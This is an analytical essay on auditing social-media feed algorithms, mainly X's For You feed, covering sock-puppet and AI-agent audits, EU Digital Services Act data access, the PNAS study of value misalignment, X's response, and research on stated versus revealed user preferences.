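Toxic posts have the highest percentage, but political posts gained the most space, about five more in every hundred. The averages also hide a large split: the For You feed had far more toxic posts than the Following feed for left-leaning accounts, and no clear change for right-leaning ones. Right-leaning posts gained about equally with both groups, so the algorithm was not simply giving each side what it agreed with. (The overall fall in left-leaning posts could be chance, but the 17% fall for right-leaning accounts probably isn't.)

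Wang and colleagues found the algorithmic feed less extreme, which seems to conflict with these results, but they rated the outlets behind news links, whereas Morosini and colleagues rated the text of every post. A feed can link to partisan outlets less often while showing angry posts without links more often. The audits also took place a year apart, one of them around an election.

The agents are the main weakness of the newer audit. GPT-4o may misjudge what a progressive or a conservative would like, and its likes shaped the feed. The prompt also required the agents to engage with at least one post in every five. All the accounts were new, so X had less data about them than about most users. The baseline also partly reflected X's recommendations, because the agents had chosen whom to follow from X's page of suggested accounts.

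On the other hand, the agents allowed a test that would be very hard to run with people. Some accounts playing the same character gave X a different age, a name associated with another gender, or a different location, while the prompt governing their behaviour stayed the same. Averaged over all the characters, none of these changes had a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests. Within single characters, 26 of 252 effects were significant at the 5% level, about twice as many as chance would produce, and they went in different directions. So X probably responds to such details, but differently for different users.

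Fake accounts can also seek out harmful content deliberately. In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) built a program that learns by trial and error which actions steer TikTok's feed toward a chosen kind of video. It likes or skips a video, checks whether the next one is closer to the target, and adjusts. In one test, it got TikTok to show it twice as much negative content about mental health as a control account received. A regulator could use this method to find out how easily a teenager's feed might shift toward such content, but not how many teenagers' feeds do, because the program steers toward it on purpose.

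### Rebuilding the algorithm from its code

When a company publishes its code, researchers can change one part and see what happens. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm and ran it in a simulation based on tweets about the 2024 election, to find out why posts that link to unreliable websites spread so well. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up an average of 33.0% of engagement for unreliable sources and 46.4% for reliable ones. Since the algorithm adds up all the predicted actions, a post can make up for a lack of replies with enough likes and reposts.

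Changing the weights in the simulation did little to reduce the advantage of unreliable sources, and sometimes increased it. A threshold did reduce it. The system marked down any post that it didn't expect to draw enough replies or quotes, however many likes the post might get. No audit of a live feed could have traced the problem to the formula's use of addition, because outsiders can't swap one formula for another on X.

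But a simulation's accuracy depends on how well it imitates users and X's trained ranking model, which the company keeps private. Morosini and colleagues add that what a feed amplifies often results from the goals a company trains its system to optimize, so it may not be visible in the code. The simulation is better for explaining a pattern than for showing that the pattern exists on X.

### Separating the inventory from the ranking

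The For You feed differs from the Following feed both in its order and in its added posts from strangers, and the percentages from Morosini and colleagues mix the two changes, as they point out themselves. An auditor who could also score the inventory could pull them apart:

For You ÷ Following = (inventory ÷ Following) × (For You ÷ inventory)

For the user whose average for tradition rose from 1.2 to 1.5, the inventory might be half posts from followed accounts, averaging 1.2, and half posts from strangers, averaging 2.4. The whole inventory would then average 1.8. Adding strangers' posts would have raised tradition by 50% (1.8 ÷ 1.2 = 1.5), and ranking would then have lowered it by 17% (1.5 ÷ 1.8 = 0.83). Together, these changes produce the 25% rise (1.5 × 0.83 = 1.25). A critic who knew only about the 25% might ask X to change its ranking weights, even though the ranking already lowers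 tradition and the retrieval model caused the rise.

Outsiders can't see X's inventory, but they can sort the posts in a For You feed by whether the user follows the author. If the followed accounts' posts average 1.2 there too and the strangers' posts average 1.8, a feed with equal numbers of each averages 1.5, and the strangers account for the entire rise. This comparison works fairly well for followed accounts because both feeds draw on the same people, though the For You feed may include older posts. For strangers, it can't separate the effect of the retrieval model from that of the ranking model. An average of 1.8 could mean that the retrieval model fetched posts averaging 2.4 and the ranking model left out many of the most traditional ones, or that the retrieval model fetched posts averaging 1.0 and the ranking model selected the most traditional.

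Li and Gao can avoid this problem because their rebuilt system has its own inventory. They can hold it fixed, change the scoring rule and attribute any difference to the ranking. X could do the same with its real system by saving the few thousand candidates for each request and their scores.

The user's past behaviour influences both steps. Suppose a woman has spent years liking posts about village festivals. The retrieval model finds more of them among strangers' posts, and the ranking model predicts that she will like those too. Her For You feed then amplifies tradition, but largely because of her own past likes. Efstratiou and colleagues report a common objection to audits with fake accounts, which is that without controlling for behaviour, nobody can say that the algorithm itself favours a kind of post.

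Outsiders can run accounts in pairs. The first account imitates a real user's choices, and the second starts the same way but then follows the platform's recommendations at random. If the second sees more posts about tradition, for example, the recommendations are promoting tradition more than the user's own choices would. Auditors need this comparison to separate the algorithm's effect from the user's. If they only want to know whether a feed matches what its user values, they can measure the feed itself, since the user sees the same posts whoever is responsible.

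### How quickly audits go out of date

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) tried to repeat earlier sock-puppet studies and found that their results often held only for a short time. Two new accounts each scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. One of them also performed an additional action, such as liking videos on a certain topic. The study judged the effect of that action by how much more the two feeds differed than the feeds of accounts that behaved identically.

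Repeating the work took about nine person-months over five months. TikTok had changed its web pages, so the old code no longer ran, and the bots now had to handle advertisements and live streams. The researchers also had to fix problems in the original designs and choose topics that were still current.

The researchers ran the audit in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after the first study. Watching a video for longer, or more than once, now had the strongest effect on the feed, whereas in the first study it was following an account. This may not mean that TikTok had changed its priorities. The researchers used European privacy law to request TikTok's records of their bots, and these suggested that in some tests the likes and follows may never have counted. The follow button on the website did not seem to work even for ordinary users.

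Small changes to an audit's design, such as measuring the divergence between two feeds differently or choosing slightly different topics, could also lead to a completely different conclusion. Audits repeated within a short period did agree, which suggests that they were measuring something real that later changed. Mosnar and colleagues want audits to run continuously so that researchers can tell changes in the algorithm from changes in what people post.

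The audits of X have the same problem. Even the AI agents collected their posts in November 2024, before X published its Grok-based design and new weights in 2026, so the findings may or may not still hold.

### What researchers can demand under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some of the data they now have to collect themselves. It applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, which include X, TikTok and Meta's platforms. The EU added Reddit in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

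Article 40 treats public and private data differently, as the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain. For data that anyone can see on the site, such as public posts and their like counts, researchers apply directly to the platform. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect personal data, but they need not work at a university. For private data, they must belong to a research institution and apply to a national regulator for the status of "vetted researcher". The regulator in the country where the platform is based, usually Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, normally decides within 80 working days.

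In both cases the research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to elections, fundamental rights or children. An audit of which values a feed promotes would have to show a connection to one of these risks. Simply wanting to know whether X favours achievement over caring would probably not be enough.

Platforms differ greatly in how they handle requests for public data. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that they disagree even about what counts as public. Bruns writes elsewhere that X rejects about three quarters of researchers' applications, while TikTok approves about three quarters. Approved applicants may still be unable to do much with the data. Democracy Reporting International (2025) complains that TikTok makes civil-society groups work inside a restricted computing environment that prevents meaningful analysis. The European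 Commission lists the first fine under the Digital Services Act, against X, among its efforts to enforce access to public data (*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026).

Private data would help more with measuring amplification, because it could include the inventory and the results of a platform's own experiments. Researchers have been able to apply for it since late October 2025. By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications, but an EU official quoted in Brandstätter (2026), *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, said that nobody had yet obtained access. On 16 September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference in Hamburg that regulators had still not approved any applications, according to Bruns.

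The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) is one team's account of having its request for TikTok data rejected. The team applied on the day the application portal opened, and two of its members had already taken part in a trial of the process. Almost four months later, the Irish regulator replied that the application had failed five of the seven conditions. The regulator found, among other things, that the team had not proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers or said enough about their independence from commercial interests.

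Applicants also have to name the data they want without knowing exactly what a platform keeps. The act's rules call for platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller described the ones published so far as superficial. A team that wanted X's inventory would have to guess whether X stores the posts it considered but did not show.

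## What does X's feed amplify, and does it match what its users value?

The audits of X described so far measured politics, news quality and toxicity. Measuring human values the same way requires feeds from real users, a value score for every post, and a record of what each user cares about. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) combined all three in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They found that the accounts people follow on X mostly post in line with their followers' values. But when the algorithm picks from those posts, it tends to favour posts expressing values that those followers rank low. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 17 August 2026, and X's former head of product responded publicly the next day.

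### Feeds from 715 Americans

In September and October 2024, Epstein and colleagues recruited 715 active users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party to resemble the American population. Each person installed a browser extension that collected posts from their feeds, on average 207 from For You and 776 from Following. The extension in the team's earlier study of raters downloaded both feeds at the same time.

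The researchers used their fine-tuned language model to score the posts for Schwartz's 19 values, adjusting the scores to account for how different people read posts. They then identified which posts from followed accounts the algorithm had promoted to the For You feed. Because the baseline includes only posts from followed accounts, the result mostly reflects how X ranks posts rather than which strangers' posts its retrieval model finds.

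Followed accounts supply only part of a For You feed. According to *Twitter Thoughts For You* (2026), a LessWrong blog post, Twitter put their share at about 50% in 2023. In February 2026 the researcher Jonathan Stray had an AI agent count the posts in his feed and found that 16% came from accounts he followed. Two people who repeated the test got 5% and 11%. Three feeds are too few to show much about X as a whole, but an audit limited to followed accounts would have missed most of what these three people saw.

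### Which values rose and which fell

Epstein and colleagues used a regression to estimate how a post's chance of being promoted changes as it expresses a value more strongly. A positive coefficient means the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that expressed the value strongly, and a negative one means it was less likely to.

Values often appear together, which makes their effects hard to separate. A post praising the police, for example, might express conformity to rules, societal security and tradition. The researchers therefore reduced the 19 scores to four combined patterns, which kept 90% of the variation, and estimated the effect of each pattern. They then used these four estimates to calculate a coefficient for each value, so each coefficient partly reflects the other values that tend to appear in the same posts. Dependability may have a negative coefficient largely because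 it tends to appear with caring.

| Group | Coefficient for the group | Coefficients for some of its values |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | +0.133 | conformity to rules +0.023, societal security +0.021, tradition +0.017 |
| Openness to change | +0.034 | |
| Self-enhancement | −0.036 | |
| Self-transcendence | −0.054 | caring −0.012, dependability −0.009, equality and justice −0.006, protecting nature −0.003 |

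The two columns come from different calculations, so a group's coefficient is not the sum of the coefficients for its values. Each coefficient shows the direction of an effect and how it compares with others in the same column. The coefficients are not percentages, unlike the numbers in the audit with AI agents.

The pattern only partly fits the claim that engagement ranking favours individualistic values. When Epstein and colleagues merged the four groups into two, the values concerned with oneself (openness to change and self-enhancement) had a coefficient of 0.023, compared with 0.002 for the values concerned with others (conservation and self-transcendence). But each pair combines a group that rose with one that fell. The algorithm promoted posts about novelty and independence and demoted posts about success and power. It most strongly promoted posts about rules, safety and tradition,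 which are not individualistic values.

The timing may have contributed. The researchers collected the feeds in the last weeks of a presidential campaign, when posts about crime and the border may have drawn more reactions than usual.

### Comparing the algorithm with its users

The researchers used a survey to learn what people value. In the PNAS article, Epstein and colleagues refer to "self-stated values", and they have released the survey data. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) also describes a survey, and Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* mentions a "values inventory" that participants filled in. Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, a popular account in the researchers' own voice, instead refers to values that users "had expressed in their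 own posts", but the posts that the researchers scored came from the participants' feeds. A survey is the better method because people write posts for an audience, and a language model would have had to guess their values from those posts.

The survey ranks 19 values by how important they are to each person, and the regression ranks the same values by how much the algorithm promotes them. Spearman's rank correlation compares the two rankings, with −1 meaning that one is the reverse of the other. The table illustrates this with five of the values and two invented users.

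| Value | Rank by amplification on X | User A's priorities | User B's priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity to rules | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Societal security | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Tradition | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Equality and justice | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Caring | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| **Correlation with amplification** | | **−0.9** | **0.1** |

Epstein and colleagues calculated this correlation for each participant and averaged the results. They did the same for how often each value appeared in posts from accounts the participant follows, and for the participant's impression of what the algorithm amplifies.

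| Compared with users' stated values | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | 0.302 | no difference between the parties | |
| What the algorithm amplified | −0.150 | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same, in a second study | | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| What users thought it amplified | | 0.031 | 0.162 |

Users' values moderately match the content from accounts they follow. The mismatch with amplified content is small for the average user, and for Republicans there is hardly any relationship. Their correlation was slightly negative in the main study and slightly positive in the replication, whose design the researchers had registered in advance. Fast Company Middle East reports that amplified content is "more than four times more misaligned" for Democrats, but this ratio comes from dividing by a number close to zero, and it would be meaningless with the replication's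 positive figure for Republicans. The finding that held up in both studies is that amplified content runs against the average Democrat's values.

X may still treat Democrats and Republicans the same. In the table of invented users, the algorithm promotes the same values for both users, yet it is badly misaligned only with User A. Epstein and colleagues report coefficients for all users together. If they compared everyone with that one list, the gap between the parties would show only that Republicans' priorities are closer to it, which is to be expected when rules, security and tradition top the list. Finding out whether X serves the parties differently would require separate coefficients for each.

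A single list might also explain why the overall figure is negative. In an experiment with 141 American users of X, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues picked out each person's four highest priorities among the values that appeared in their feed. Universal concern (equality and justice) was one of the four for 55 people and caring for 39, while tradition was one for only 17 and conformity to rules for 16. An algorithm that promotes tradition and rules to everybody will clash with most people's priorities, even if it learns nothing from their arguments. (Societal security, which X also promoted, was popular, with 45 people.)

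The 95% confidence interval that Epstein and colleagues give for the overall figure, −0.169 to −0.132, may also be too narrow. If they used one list for everyone, a mistake in its order would shift all 715 correlations together, and an interval based on differences between people would not account for it.

### A feed can still match its user

A negative correlation between a user's values and amplification means the algorithm moves the feed away from those values. The feed may still match them fairly well, because the algorithm starts from posts that do. Suppose a woman ranks caring far above tradition, and 30% of the posts from accounts she follows express caring while 10% express tradition. If the algorithm changes these shares to 27% and 12%, it has amplified the value she ranks lower, but her feed still contains more than twice as many posts about caring as about tradition.

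This may be why users' impressions were more favourable than the measurements. Both Democrats and Republicans thought X amplified values slightly in line with their own, and Epstein and colleagues conclude that people underestimate the misalignment. But users see the finished feed and can only guess what the algorithm left out. A correlation between users' values and the finished feed would better measure how well X serves them, but the article's main results do not include one.

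Some independent evidence suggests that people would choose differently from the algorithm. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users directly which tweets they wanted to see, so the results don't depend on the language model or the list of 19 values. Users only slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to those in their chronological feeds, and they liked its political tweets less. The feeds date from February 2023, when X was still called Twitter, so the dissatisfaction predates the 2024 campaign.

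### Do replies explain the mismatch?

Epstein and colleagues suggest that learning from users' replies makes X's algorithm promote posts that don't match those users' values, even if they follow accounts that do. People like and repost what they agree with, but they often reply to argue. X's formula gives a predicted reply much more weight than a predicted like, so it shows people more of the kind of posts they argue with. They reply to those too, and the feed moves further from their values.

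To see whether people reply in order to argue, the researchers recorded what participants did on X for 24 hours after collecting their feeds. The table shows how well the values that drew each type of action matched the participants' own.

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Like | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Reply | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that fit people's values. Replies clearly differ, but they don't clearly favour posts that clash with those values. Both figures for replies are close to zero, so people seem to reply without much regard to whether a post fits. Stanford HAI's summary, that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, reverses the overall pattern, because replies were only 6.8% of the recorded actions and the rest were likes and reposts.

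The sample of replies is also very small. The records, which presumably include the replication, cover 1,023 people who viewed posts 31,536 times. Only 149 of these people liked, reposted or replied to posts that had value scores, for a total of 961 actions. If 6.8% of those actions were replies, the figures in the bottom row are based on about 65 replies. The figures also don't distinguish hostile replies from friendly ones, because they describe the post and not the reply. For example, someone who replies to a post about strict policing may be thanking its author.

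The claim that X gives replies great weight is better supported. Epstein and colleagues cite the weights that Twitter published in 2023, which made a predicted reply count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Replies are rare, but a weight this large can more than offset that. If 6.8 of every 100 actions are replies and the rest are treated as likes, the replies contribute 91.8 points (13.5 each) and the likes 46.6 (0.5 each). Replies therefore supply about two thirds of the total if the algorithm's predictions match these frequencies. With the weights that X published in August 2026, the share would be 42%.

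This calculation leaves out the dozens of other actions that X predicts, and nobody outside the company knows which weights it was using when the researchers collected the feeds. A large weight on replies only makes the prediction about replies count for more. It doesn't make the algorithm learn more from a reply than from a like, contrary to what press accounts of the study suggest.

The last part of the explanation, that arguing makes the feed worse, remains untested. The researchers recorded people's replies after collecting the feeds, so those replies cannot have caused the amplification they measured and only indicate what people usually reply to. To test the feedback loop, researchers would have to follow the same people for weeks and check whether a burst of arguing comes before a rise in clashing posts.

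Replies also seem too weak to explain the whole mismatch. For Democrats, the correlations were 0.408 for reposts, 0.254 for likes and −0.070 for replies. A formula that combines the three should normally produce a figure within that range, but the correlation for amplification was −0.229. For Republicans, all three actions had positive correlations, yet the main study found a slightly negative one for amplification. The true correlation for replies may be much lower than a sample of 65 replies could reveal. Otherwise, something else must be pushing posts that clash with users' values up the feed.

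Other people's behaviour is a plausible explanation for why X's feed amplifies values that some of its users don't hold. Epstein and colleagues also looked at the total likes, reposts and replies that each post had received from everyone on X. Widely popular posts matched participants' values less well than posts the participants had liked or reposted themselves, and they matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. The researchers attribute this to how much of X's popular content expresses values that Republicans hold. If the ranking model has learned that most people react to such posts, it may promote them even to Democrats who never argue with anyone on X.

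The differences between the parties give the researchers' explanation some support. Democrats' likes and reposts fit their values better than Republicans' did, so an algorithm guided by those actions alone should have served Democrats better. Only replies and overall popularity favoured Republicans, as amplification did. But this evidence can't separate the effect of replies from that of popularity, and Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism still needs a causal test with much more data. Epstein also told 404 Media that the gap might exist because X has more right-wing content or because Democrats are more ready to engage with posts they dislike (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).

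### X's reply

The researchers scored values rather than anger, although that headline and Engadget's both describe the study as being about ragebait, posts designed to make people angry enough to respond. A calm post in favour of stricter border control may clash with a progressive's values, while a furious post about cruelty to refugees may fit them.

X did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, wrote on X on 18 August 2026 that the finding was "no longer true". He said the part of the algorithm that predicts replies had been the largest cause of ragebait, and the company knew that angry replies led people to see more of it. In July, X had given the reply predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", which Bier said had reduced ragebait by roughly 90%.

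The first part of this statement is the best evidence so far for the researchers' explanation, because it comes from someone who could see X's internal data. The second part is harder to assess because X has not published the measurements behind it or defined ragebait. Engadget's reporter wrote that their own feed suggested otherwise.

As JOPR points out, the bonus for mutual followers in the published code raises the reply weight from 5 to 20, a fourfold increase, not a 15-fold one. The bonus doesn't reduce the reply weight for strangers' posts, but it can lift friends' posts above them.

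Suppose a stranger's provocative post has a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. With the August weights it scores 0.16, and the discount for accounts that the user doesn't follow reduces this to 0.12. A friend's holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply. The bonus raises the photo's score from 0.075 to 0.15, which moves it above the stranger's post. But a user who follows only politicians and news outlets, none of whom follow back, gets no benefit from the change.

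Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) reports that Bier had announced what seems to be the same change on 13 July, calling it a "small tweak" to show people more posts from those they follow back. The complaint at the time was that replies had come to feel like a battleground among strangers. Consistent with the announcement, *Twitter Thoughts For You* reports that posts from followed accounts rose from 27% of the author's own feed in April to 37% after the change, though these figures don't measure how angry the posts were.

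At some point, X had also lowered the reply weight for everyone else from 27 times the weight of a like to 10 times. Bier did not mention this change in the post, but it may have mattered more for posts from strangers than the bonus for friends did.

X has since gone further. According to Mick, it introduced labels in November for posts that push people to reply. X says it does not count predicted replies when it ranks these posts. One of the switches for this is missing from the public code, so outsiders can't tell whether the rule is in force. The rule seems to be aimed at posts such as "Tell me I'm wrong". It probably wouldn't cover a politician's statement that infuriates opponents without asking them to reply.

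X could test whether the weight it gives replies contributes to the mismatch between users' values and those in their feeds by removing that weight for a random group of users. If the values in their feeds moved closer to their own, the reply weight would be at least part of the cause. The feed data is from 2024, so it can't show whether the mismatch remains after the changes made since.

### What fills the feed

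A smaller, more recent measurement seems to contradict the PNAS study. In July 2025, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues examined the For You feeds of 47 American participants in a re-ranking experiment and found that the most prominent values were pleasure and novelty rather than rules and tradition.

They measured what they call value strength. For each value, they took the score from 0 to 6 that GPT-4o had given every post, and counted posts near the top of the feed more heavily, because users are more likely to notice them:

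value strength = score of 1st post ÷ log₂2 + score of 2nd post ÷ log₂3 + score of 3rd post ÷ log₂4 + …

A post that scores 6 for caring adds 6 points to the feed's total if it comes first, 3.8 if it comes second and 1.4 if it comes twentieth. A feed of 20 posts that all scored 6 would total about 42 points.

Hedonism had an average strength of 8.86 and stimulation 7.13, on a scale that goes up to 42. Values with a personal focus, such as achievement, averaged 4.14, and values with a social focus, such as caring and tradition, averaged 1.55. Dividing these numbers by 7.04, the sum of the position weights for 20 posts, converts them to average scores between 0 and 6. Hedonism then averages 1.3, personal values 0.6 and social values 0.2, so most posts express any given value faintly or not at all.

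Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as support for the view that optimizing for engagement favours individualistic values. But they measured only what was present in the feed, with no baseline to show what the algorithm had changed. People post a great many jokes, meals and football clips, and a chronological feed might be just as full of hedonism. The PNAS study has a baseline, and asks a different question of different posts:

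| | Epstein and colleagues | Jahanbakhsh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 715, in autumn 2024 | 47, in July 2025 |
| Posts | From followed accounts | From the For You feed, including strangers' posts |
| Question | Which values does the algorithm promote? | Which values are most prominent? |
| Main result | Conservation rises most, self-transcendence falls most | Hedonism and stimulation are strongest |

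Both results can hold for the same feed. Suppose hedonism averages 1.40 in the posts from followed accounts and 1.30 in the For You feed, while conformity to rules rises from 0.20 to 0.25. The algorithm has amplified conformity by 25% and reduced hedonism by 7%, yet hedonism is still about five times as strong. A user would notice the jokes but probably not the shift toward rules. The studies also agree in part, since Epstein and colleagues found that X also promoted openness to change, the group of values that includes stimulation.

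The ranking of values in the 47 feeds also depends on the classifier. GPT-4o was less accurate than a single human rater on only three of the 19 values (stimulation, hedonism and achievement). The difference was at most 0.21 points, but small errors matter when average scores are this low. If GPT-4o scored every post half a point too high for hedonism, it would add 3.5 to that value's strength. Correcting this error would lower hedonism from 8.86 to about 5.3, which is still above the average for personal values but below the 7.13 for stimulation.

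## Should a feed follow what people say they value or what they do?

X tends to amplify values that its users rank low, which is a fault only if a feed should follow what people say they value. Platforms have mostly assumed that what people click, watch and reply to shows what they want. Economists call this evidence revealed preferences and have often trusted it more than stated preferences, because what people say can be a poor predictor of what they do.

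Supporters of user-tuned feeds answer that behaviour is a poor guide to what people want on reflection. They also argue that a few companies should not set the values of public conversation, and that users differ too much for one ranking to suit them all. Someone could accept any one of these arguments and reject the others.

### Chips, salad and one more video

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, imagines someone who scrolls past one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. They may enjoy such videos and want more, or the video may have caught their eye even though they think such videos are a waste of time. They may have hated it, or stopped scrolling because their spouse was talking to them. An algorithm that uses only behaviour records the same twelve seconds in every case, and will probably show them more videos like it. Brown is concerned with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt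 called second-order desires, which are desires about our own desires. For example, a person can want to watch celebrity gossip and wish they didn't want to.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model this conflict mathematically. They compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would be fine.

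In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and gets an average value v from each post until it has had enough. Reading a post also uses up time that would have been worth W elsewhere. After each post, there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, it gains nothing from further posts, but there is a probability p each time that the impulsive self carries on to the next one anyway. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. For an average visit:

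posts seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the posts that the user wanted and the second covers those they saw after they had had enough. If the net benefit would be negative, the user foresees this and stays away. Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1:

| Feed | q | p | Posts seen | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
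| More interesting | 0.93 | 0 | about 14 | about 7 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 (19 if the user came) | 0 (−4 if the user came) |

The more interesting feed and the more moreish one both lengthen the visit by about four posts, but the more interesting feed raises the user's benefit, while the more moreish one reduces it to almost zero. A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell these outcomes apart. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, visits get longer until they reach 15 posts, when the benefit is zero, and beyond that point the user quits.

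The platform in this model aims to make its users happy rather than to profit. It harms them because it misreads their behaviour, and a browser extension that re-ranked posts by its user's past clicks would make the same mistake. But Kleinberg and colleagues show that if more moreish posts are also more valuable to the reflective self, engagement and benefit can rise together for a while before they diverge.

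The model also suggests a defence of engagement ranking. Since the reflective self decides whether to open the app, how often people come back should be better evidence of what they want than how long they stay. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Several platforms had kept some users on chronological feeds for months or years, and those users came back less often.

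This is good evidence that the platforms' rankings beat newest-first order. It is weaker evidence about ranking by engagement alone, because those rankings also used other signals, such as scores for quality. And in the model, a user opens the app whether the benefit is 1 or 7, so people may keep returning to a feed that serves them badly.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

A direct test is to ask people about the posts an algorithm picks for them, as Milli and colleagues did in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They shuffled together the top ten tweets from each participant's algorithmic feed and the top ten from their chronological feed, then asked about each tweet, including whether the participant wanted to "be shown tweets like" it.

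The table shows the algorithm's effect compared with the chronological feed, in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much the answers varied within the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors of political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
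| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Readers' opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

Of the political tweets the algorithm picked, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, and by that measure it was much more clearly a success than it was in these survey answers. Still, the differences in the table are modest, and the algorithm made readers slightly happier as well as angrier.

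Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, about twenty per person. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed, with ties broken at random. Compared with Twitter's selection, this feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile, and it left readers happier.

But almost all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers also felt no differently about either side than after reading Twitter's selection. Twitter's algorithm had shown people a larger share of political tweets from the other side than the chronological feed did (16%, against 11%), and choosing tweets by what people said they wanted undid this.

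The small pool of tweets may explain part of this. Half of them came from the engagement algorithm, so the pool may have held few civil tweets from the other side. A platform with thousands of candidate tweets could offer more, but people might not pick them, which bears on the fear of filter bubbles.

### News for an invented reader

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, looked for a similar gap in the news habits of 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Each person had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them, according to how much of each they would want in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but they didn't engage with those sources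 any more than with low-quality ones. (Quality here mostly meant the reliability ratings of NewsGuard, a company that assesses news outlets.)

The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers excluded people who didn't have one. Their test for a gap was also easy to meet. They counted someone as having one if that person engaged with a type of low-quality post after giving that type one coin or none. Splitting ten coins evenly among eight posts gives each only 1.25, so a person who gave a post one coin may not have minded it much.

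The second half of the study, an interview, is more informative. Each participant chose one of three invented people (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) and said what values should guide that person's feed. They then ranked or threw out 15 posts and compared the result with a feed ranked by engagement. The feeds they made had more trustworthy sources near the top, and resembled the engagement feed less than random selections did. Eleven participants mentioned accuracy as a value, and five mentioned entertainment.

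Unlike the Twitter users, the participants also kept a fair mix of political views. One didn't want the invented reader to be stuck believing that their own side are "the good guys". The pool of posts was deliberately mixed, which must have helped. But the participants were also deciding what somebody else ought to see, and people may choose a more balanced feed for others than they would for themselves. Kim and colleagues used invented readers so that participants would feel less pressure to look good, but acknowledge that people might reason differently about their own feeds.

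Four participants ended up with something close to the engagement feed. Two did so on purpose because they approached the task as a company would; one of them said the goal was to keep people on the site as long as possible. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable. People like them might do better by stating a value and letting software find the posts, if the software can recognise accuracy better than they can.

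### Do people flatter themselves?

People give up nothing by saying in a survey that they want science and fact-checks, so they can say it and go on reading gossip. Answers also depend on the question. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, several participants had found that people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry. On five-point scales, it was hard to get any answer other than a 4 or a 5.

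Vanity doesn't explain the Twitter results very well, though. People who wanted to seem fair-minded would presumably have rejected attacks on their political opponents, but the users kept them. Brown also cites an experiment in which people had something at stake. The economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set screen-time limits on their phones that they could not easily override. 78% set limits that constrained them and kept using them to the end of the experiment, without being paid to do so. The experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. These people acted on their stated wish to use their phones less once they had a way to.

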